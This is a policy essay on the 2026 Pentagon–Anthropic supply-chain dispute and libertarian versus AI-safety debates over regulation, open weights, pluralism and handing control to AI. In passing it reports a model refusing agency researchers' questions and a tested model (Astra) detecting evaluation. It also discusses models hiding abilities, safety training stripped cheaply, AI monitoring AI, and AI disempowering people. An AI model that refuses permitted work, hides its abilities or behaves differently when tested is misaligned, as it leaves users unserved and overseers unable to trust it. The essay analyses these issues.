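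In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, President Trump posted that the government would cancel the company's contract.

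On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. His department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Officials normally use this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It bars a company's products from the department and from its contractors' military work. Hegseth also ordered military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic.

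The US military seems to have found Claude useful. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says the military reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

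### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
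| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against it | In force, request for rehearing undecided |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

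The Washington court disagreed about the motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and considered his failure to follow the required procedure beforehand harmless. The judges relied partly on two incidents described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought officials could reasonably fear that a model would refuse to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

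Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out weaknesses in this evidence. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The surviving order is much narrower than Hegseth's original threats. It covers the department's purchases and its contractors' work on them, and contractors have to act only when the department instructs them in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions get in the way of the government's aims.

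On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. By early December, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

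### The right to refuse a customer

Ball had drafted much of the administration's AI policy, but he called its treatment of Anthropic "attempted corporate murder". In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) quotes him with approval, even though Ball opposes most proposals for the government oversight of frontier AI that Wiblin has advocated for years. Wiblin also notes that OpenAI and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, supported its case.

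Wiblin and Patel both thought the government could reasonably have stopped buying from Anthropic. Patel said that as defence secretary he would probably have refused the deal. He imagined Elon Musk selling satellite internet to a future Democratic administration, with a right to cut it off if Musk decided that a war lacked Congress's approval. No army could depend on a supplier with that power. But Patel objected to the attempt to ruin a company for declining to sell on the government's terms. Libertarians should find this distinction easy to accept, because freedom of contract includes the freedom to refuse.

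The Pentagon's best argument is that contractors who make weapons could hardly use Claude on military contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. But his description is broader than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion, and it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to order contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether.

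Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, thought that elected leaders should make rules for the military, and that even a term such as "civilian" involves judgements a company shouldn't make. Wiblin accepted that this might be a reason to end the contract, but replied that democracy doesn't require anyone to supply whatever the government demands. He also cited a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans said that AI companies should be able to restrict military use as said that the military should decide for itself. A follower of Nozick would hold that neither the military nor a majority of voters has the right to force a programmer to work, whatever the poll found.

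The writer Ben Thompson thought Anthropic had been naive, because no state would tolerate a private company with so much power. Wiblin answered that an action can be predictable and still be wrong. Events have not clearly supported either view. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still listed its shares in November at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

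### Patel's case against vague safety laws

Patel thinks safety advocates, including Anthropic, have been naive to ask for regulation, a conclusion that many of Anthropic's supporters reject. He argues that officials could interpret "catastrophic risk", "autonomy risk" and "threats to national security" however they want, so a law based on these terms would hand a would-be despot "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticised the president's tariffs, or say that it posed an autonomy risk because its developer had trained it to refuse illegal orders.

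His evidence is that officials had already stretched laws unrelated to AI. Congress wrote the supply-chain rules with the Chinese company Huawei in mind. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Earlier, the National Security Agency had interpreted a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation as permission to collect nearly every American phone record.

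These examples also weaken his argument, because officials found ways to attack Anthropic without an AI law. Opposing new laws won't take that power away, which is why Ball would rather define the state's role early.

Wiblin doesn't mention Patel, but he answers a similar complaint from Marc Andreessen, who accused people of wanting government control of AI and then opposing it once they got it. Wiblin compares them to someone who lets a fire chief close streets for safety and objects when the chief demands bribes to open them. This fully answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it is a weaker answer to Patel, who predicts that giving governments power over AI for safety will lead them to misuse it.

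Better drafting could help. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. A chatbot's opinion of tariffs couldn't meet that test. However, the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does little about the danger Patel describes. The Washington ruling, which came after his essay, also supports his argument, because the judges resolved unclear wording in the government's favour on national security grounds.

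Patel's warning matters most for laws that let an official suspend a model. A hostile Commerce Secretary could do much more harm with the suspension power in the proposed FRONTIER Act than a hostile attorney general could with SB 53's small fines.

Patel admits that he doesn't know how to design a safe regulator. He also accepts that a company acting alone to pay for better safeguards falls behind its competitors. He would ban specific destructive acts, such as launching cyberattacks, and pass laws against governments using AI for surveillance.

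### State-run laboratories and state shareholdings

Some people want the government to build advanced AI itself. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called letting a start-up develop superintelligence "an insane proposition", and he expected a government project to take over. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project could guard its models more closely than a company can, and its managers could slow down without losing to a domestic rival.

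A single national AI project could give one chain of command exclusive access to the best AI in the country. Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to avoid such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to guard against a coup if they do build one. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025 that China might sabotage such a project because it would look like a bid for dominance.

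Patel compares AI to the industrial revolution, which also produced terrible weapons. Free countries controlled particular weapons and left most factories in private hands. But he would not accept private ownership if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, so his view depends on several organisations competing.

A government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mainly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It took no seat on Intel's board. Bernie Sanders approved because taxpayers would get a return on their money, while Rand Paul called it a step towards socialism. A similar stake in an AI developer could share the profits of AI with the public, but the government would gain financially from the growth of a company it was supposed to restrain. This conflict of interest should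 worry people who fear extinction from AI as much as it worries libertarians.

El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the federal "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 will coordinate federal policy and manage the government's dealings with AI companies. The force doesn't own or run anything. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump announced it without stating its powers or any deadlines, and he has ruled out federal AI regulation.

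Libertarians have reason to worry about the Force even though it has no legal powers, because companies may comply with government requests anyway. OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Emil Michael is one of the Force's four members, so a company may fear being treated as Anthropic was if it refuses a request. As with the June reviews, the company would have no order to challenge in court, and people who want safety rules would get no published standard.

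### Limits both camps could support

A ban on warrantless purchases of personal data is probably the easiest place for the two groups to start. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Rand Paul had sponsored an earlier version with the Democrat Ron Wyden, and nothing in the bill would slow AI safety research.

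A law against mass surveillance with AI should describe the act it forbids, because no agency will admit to doing "mass surveillance". It could, for example, forbid officials from using AI to search bulk records about Americans without a warrant. Legal limits can work slowly, as the National Security Agency's phone-records programme shows. The agency had collected the records for more than a decade before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress replaced it.

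Congress could also require the government's AI systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must. This would address Luckey's objection, because elected legislators would set the limit. The law would also protect developers who complied. At present, if a company trains its models to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend, the Pentagon could cite those refusals as a supply chain risk. Alignment researchers would want the duty limited to refusal, because a model that declines an order is much less dangerous than one that decides to fight its commanders.

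Both camps could support changing the supply-chain law so that officials have to establish hostile intent and hear from the company before they act. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked.

Agreement on autonomous weapons would be harder. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A libertarian who accepts national defence might worry that requiring approval would put American drones at a disadvantage when an enemy jams their radio links. She could more easily support a ban on using autonomous weapons against people inside the United States, where the danger of a coup is greatest.

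## One developer or many: the dispute over pluralism

Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers to guard against coups. Pluralists apply the same reasoning to all advanced AI, and want many developers, institutions and ways of life to share power over it. Most libertarians lean toward pluralism because they trust competition and distrust state-protected monopolies. Many safety researchers used to want power over advanced AI to be concentrated instead.

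### The case for fewer developers

Three companies can agree to slow down more easily than ten. If every company has to check on every other, three companies need three sets of checks and ten need 45. Fewer companies are also easier for a regulator to inspect.

Researchers worried most about a race between developers. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions alone determine the chance of disaster. Two equally skilled teams can each get ahead by being slightly less careful than the other, so both end up less careful than they wanted to be. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can each increase the danger. The danger also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities,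 which is awkward for supporters of disclosure laws. But those laws also cover precautions, and teams in the model choose their precautions without seeing anyone else's.

For similar reasons, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But people who feared a race kept starting new companies. OpenAI's founders hadn't wanted Google to control the technology, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI.

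Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that an AI company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. During outside testing, its Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and according to Rodriguez the company released it anyway.

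### Petti and the AI 2027 scenarios

Libertarians argue that restricting AI development to a few approved laboratories would amount to a monopoly. In September 2026 Matthew Petti argued in Reason that the AI safety movement was making AI less safe. He thinks would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, want to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public unable to understand AI or build defences against it. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, has a commercial reason to agree. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes him asking whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should write the world's safety standards.

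Petti's main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of fictional scenarios that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. Petti calls the other "utopian" but finds it dystopian. In his summary, the president takes control of the American laboratories, China gives way, and a benevolent AI runs a world government.

Petti gets most of the plot right. The American projects merge, and countries join a federal world government. But in the scenario, the United States plainly controls that government, which carries the United Nations name, and a small committee of officials and executives oversees the AI. Petti also treats the story as a statement of what effective altruists want. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they were trying to predict events and didn't endorse many of the choices in either ending. They wrote the happier ending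 by asking how humans would most plausibly stay in control from the point where the two endings diverge.

Petti still has a fair complaint. People who had thought hard about a good outcome could imagine reaching it only through a tiny group with enormous power, after the committee had voted 6–4 to slow down. But a forecast that power will become concentrated is also a warning, and Kokotajlo has campaigned for transparency partly because he fears that outcome.

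The charge of monopoly fits some proposals much better than others. A single national project would be a monopoly, and a strict licensing system could produce something close to one. A disclosure law would leave anyone free to compete. MIRI's proposed halt would stop anyone from building superintelligence, and therefore from monopolising it, although governments would control most of the world's computing power.

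### Toner's dynamist rules

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works in AI policy, makes a related criticism in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), also published on her blog *Rising Tide*. She borrows two terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, had recommended to her. Dynamists want a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasists want a stable world that somebody controls.

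Toner finds stasist habits in AI safety, though she doesn't think it is stasist by nature. Researchers long assumed, without much argument, that fewer leading projects would be better and that one might be best. They tried to stop misuse by keeping dangerous technology away from most people. In 2023 many of them treated licensing as the obvious policy. Toner helped run two workshops on licensing that August and concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then. People in the field also ask one another for a "theory of victory", and the answers she has heard mostly involve a single project building AGI and usually leave what happens afterward for later.

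She agrees about the dangers with the people she criticises. She counts human agency as part of dynamism, because competition is worth little to people who are dead or powerless. A lively economy of AI systems that people couldn't take part in wouldn't count as dynamic. She would therefore judge a safety policy partly by whether people could still experiment and change course after the emergency had passed.

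Postrel's dynamist rules let people act on their own knowledge, make commitments that others can enforce, and criticise and compete with one another. Toner thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits fit these rules well. She also values open-weight models, though she wants "some precautionary friction" before anyone releases the most capable ones, and she admits that she has no complete solution. Setting the right amount of friction is difficult, and a libertarian will want to know who decides.

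### Nozick's framework for utopia

Postrel also wants rules under which people can create competing sets of narrower rules. Robert Nozick had proposed something similar at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He lists people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and thinks no one kind of society would be best for all of them.

His utopia is therefore a framework, protected by the minimal state, in which people can set up whatever communities they like. A community may ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members joined freely and can leave. Nobody may impose a community on others. People would find out which ways of life work by trying them, and bad communities would lose their members. Nozick calls this a filtering process and thinks it will do better than any designer, for much the same reason that Hayek prefers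 markets to planners.

For AI, this model suggests many systems with different values. A monastery could train its AI on scripture, a commune could run one that shared everything, and nobody would have to agree on a single list of human values for every system. This is an attractive answer to Thierer's question about whose values AI will follow.

Nozick's framework assumes that communities mostly leave one another alone, but he acknowledged that real communities affect their neighbours and that somebody must settle the disputes. If one community trains a dangerous AI model, it endangers the others too, and their members can't escape the danger by moving. Pluralism about values is therefore compatible with strict common rules on catastrophic risk, though the framework offers little guidance on how strict those rules should be.

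### Buterin's defensive acceleration

One alternative to restricting dangerous technology is to build defences faster. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called this "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The d stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He shares the accelerationists' view that technology has mostly been good, but wants to choose which technologies come first.

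Buterin would speed up inventions that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Better air filters, ultraviolet lamps and quick vaccines could slow an engineered virus. More secure software and chips would make hacking harder. Tools that let people with opposing politics jointly flag false claims would help against propaganda. He thinks freedom does better where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains protected it from its neighbours.

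Some libertarians want to build defences against the state into AI itself. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) takes up the cypherpunks' idea that people should protect their privacy with encryption because they can't trust governments to restrain themselves. It calls for AI models trained to respect liberty. This plan depends on solving alignment at least as much as anyone else's does, because developers would have to train models to reliably refuse a tyrant's orders.

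Defences may not be ready in time, so in January 2025 Buterin added two fallbacks. He would first impose liability for harm, which could fall on users, the companies that deploy AI systems, developers, and anyone whose equipment an AI hijacked to cause a catastrophe. Including the owners of hijacked equipment would encourage people to secure their computers, but many libertarians would think it punished the victims of hacking.

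If liability wasn't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. A three-month training run would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years with a hundredth.

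The all-or-nothing design should appeal to libertarians because it rules out the treatment Anthropic received in June 2026, when officials restricted one company's models. But any one of the three bodies could stop everyone by refusing to sign. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing in any week, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown over a year's 156 decisions is 1 − 0.99^156, or about 79%.

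### Open-weight models

The dispute over pluralism is most practical when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. When Anthropic shut down Mythos and Fable in June, every customer lost them. If people had held copies on their own computers, no official or company could have taken the models away. Users of open-weight models can also keep their data private and adapt a model to a language with few speakers or to a rare disease. Outside researchers can study how these models work internally without asking permission.

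The same independence makes a release irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block it or withdraw the model, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues used one graphics processor and a budget of under $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model.

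How much a release matters depends on what everyone can already do, so people measure how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models took about three months on average to match a closed model's score. The gap now looks wider. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, showed a very large gap, and that no open model was yet in Fable's class. Fable was in use by 12 June, so the delay was already more than five months. The two figures come from different measures, so they don't show exactly how much the gap has grown.

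He reported that Google's newest large model was one point behind OpenAI's and four behind Anthropic's on the same index. So at the end of 2026, a few closely matched companies make the most capable AI, and everyone else can run noticeably weaker models.

Toner has used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. The gap between open and closed models helps only if people use that time to prepare. Suppose defenders have five months to repair a software flaw. If they fix half the remaining vulnerable computers each month, 3% are still vulnerable at the end, compared with 59% if they fix a tenth each month.

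A rights-based libertarian would treat publishing a model much like publishing a book and hold the criminal who misuses it responsible. A consequentialist would stress that open models make it much harder for a company or government to control everyone's access. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep the models they already have but stop them from training much stronger ones. Moderates on both sides might accept a delay, in which a developer offers a frontier model as a closed service for some months before releasing its parameters. The delay would irritate the developer but be much less drastic than a ban. It would help little against a misaligned model that hid its abilities throughout the delay.

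### One bad developer among ten

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the main danger of letting many people decide separately, which they called the unilateralist's curse. They imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so it becomes public even though the group as a whole judged correctly. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, because the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone.

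If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a catastrophic model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

A single developer would have to be eight times as careless to be as dangerous as all ten combined. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by voting. Developers could do this voluntarily, but the developer who most needs to defer is also the most confident that the others are wrong.

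The calculation reverses for tyranny. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of helping somebody seize power, and any one honest developer could stop the attempt. The attempt then succeeds only if every developer helps.

| Developers | At least one goes bad | All go bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.0125% |
| 10 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Much of the dispute over pluralism is about whether one developer's failure is enough to cause a disaster, or one honest developer is enough to prevent it. An engineered plague is closer to the first case, and a coup is closer to the second. Neither fits exactly, because developers copy one another's methods and so tend to make the same mistakes, and one honest company may not be able to stop an army. A misaligned superintelligence fits the first case if it can quickly overpower every other system. If other AI systems can hold it back,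 as Robin Hanson would expect, it is closer to the second.

The dispute over pluralism depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack. An attacker has to find only one flaw, while defenders have to repair every important computer. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by Dean Ball, mentions what some people called "Black October", when frontier AI models found critical flaws in basic internet infrastructure and people hurried to fix them. Defensive acceleration worked roughly as Buterin hoped in that case, because defenders had the best models first. But in the same month, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

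### Losing control to many AIs

Spreading AI across many developers might also fail without any attack. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over those roles, people would lose much of their bargaining power, even if thousands of companies made the systems and no system ever rebelled.

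Ball's essay describes the economic part of this by imagining a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its money better than people could, even with AI's help. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong reason to stop interfering. If this happened throughout the economy, competition would lead people to give up control gradually, through decisions that each seemed sensible.

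Suppose human-run companies grow by 5% a year, while AI-run companies start with 1% of the economy and grow by 15% a year. The AI-run companies would overtake the others after about 50 years, or after about 13 if they grew by 50% a year. Adding more developers wouldn't stop the process and might speed it up.

Libertarians have more trouble with this than with the unilateralist's curse because it looks like fair competition, as one of Soares's readers noticed. They could answer that shareholders in these companies would become rich, and that someone will always pay for some human work. But rich people without an army or useful skills have historically depended on others to protect their property.

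### The argument over handoverism

By late 2026 people in the industry used the word "handoverism" for planning to let AI systems take charge. Ball attacked the idea at Harvard on 22 October. He said many people in AI share a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the main force in society, which they see as inevitable rather than good. He pointed out that unemployment was much lower than those people would have predicted from the abilities of today's models. This is some evidence that displacement is slow, but it is weak evidence about systems that need no human help.

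Ball had now moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI, which had an interest in the subject. He announced the move on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that his new team would ask how a free society could preserve individual rights and agency. His views had also changed. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September he called for an end to the AI "race" and for more international coordination. He thought experts had lost, or would soon lose, the ability to give strong assurances about what frontier systems would do.

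Ball conceded at Harvard that if companies without human managers began to outcompete the rest, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical article in The Harvard Salient, took his remedies to include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, and concluded that his alternative to rule by machines was a government-run monopoly. This reading may be unfair to a remark about a possible future, but it shows how quickly a defence of human control can lead back to centralisation.

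Safety researchers also reject a handover. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed it, and that Boaz Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, wants humans to keep control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. Barak's plan requires the trustworthy systems to stay ahead. He thinks they won't on the present path, and he knows no good way to limit the pace of progress.

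The argument became a quarrel between companies in November. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman both spoke against giving up human control. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The critics had not named Anthropic in public. Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

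Amodei argued that the case against dictators applies equally to government by AI, since neither would be legitimate even if it made better decisions. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that he distinguishes this from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in 2024 he predicted AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to humans. Predicting this is different from wanting it, but the prediction suggests that his distinction between doing jobs and governing may be hard to maintain. According to Anthropic's share-listing documents, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

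Almost nobody openly defends handing control to AI. An essay from Forethought comes closest, arguing that if people do hand over control, they should choose AI systems that think carefully about ethics, so that the moral mistakes of this century don't become permanent. Mowshowitz thinks the companies actually have no plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence, which would require the kind of control over computing that libertarians fear most.
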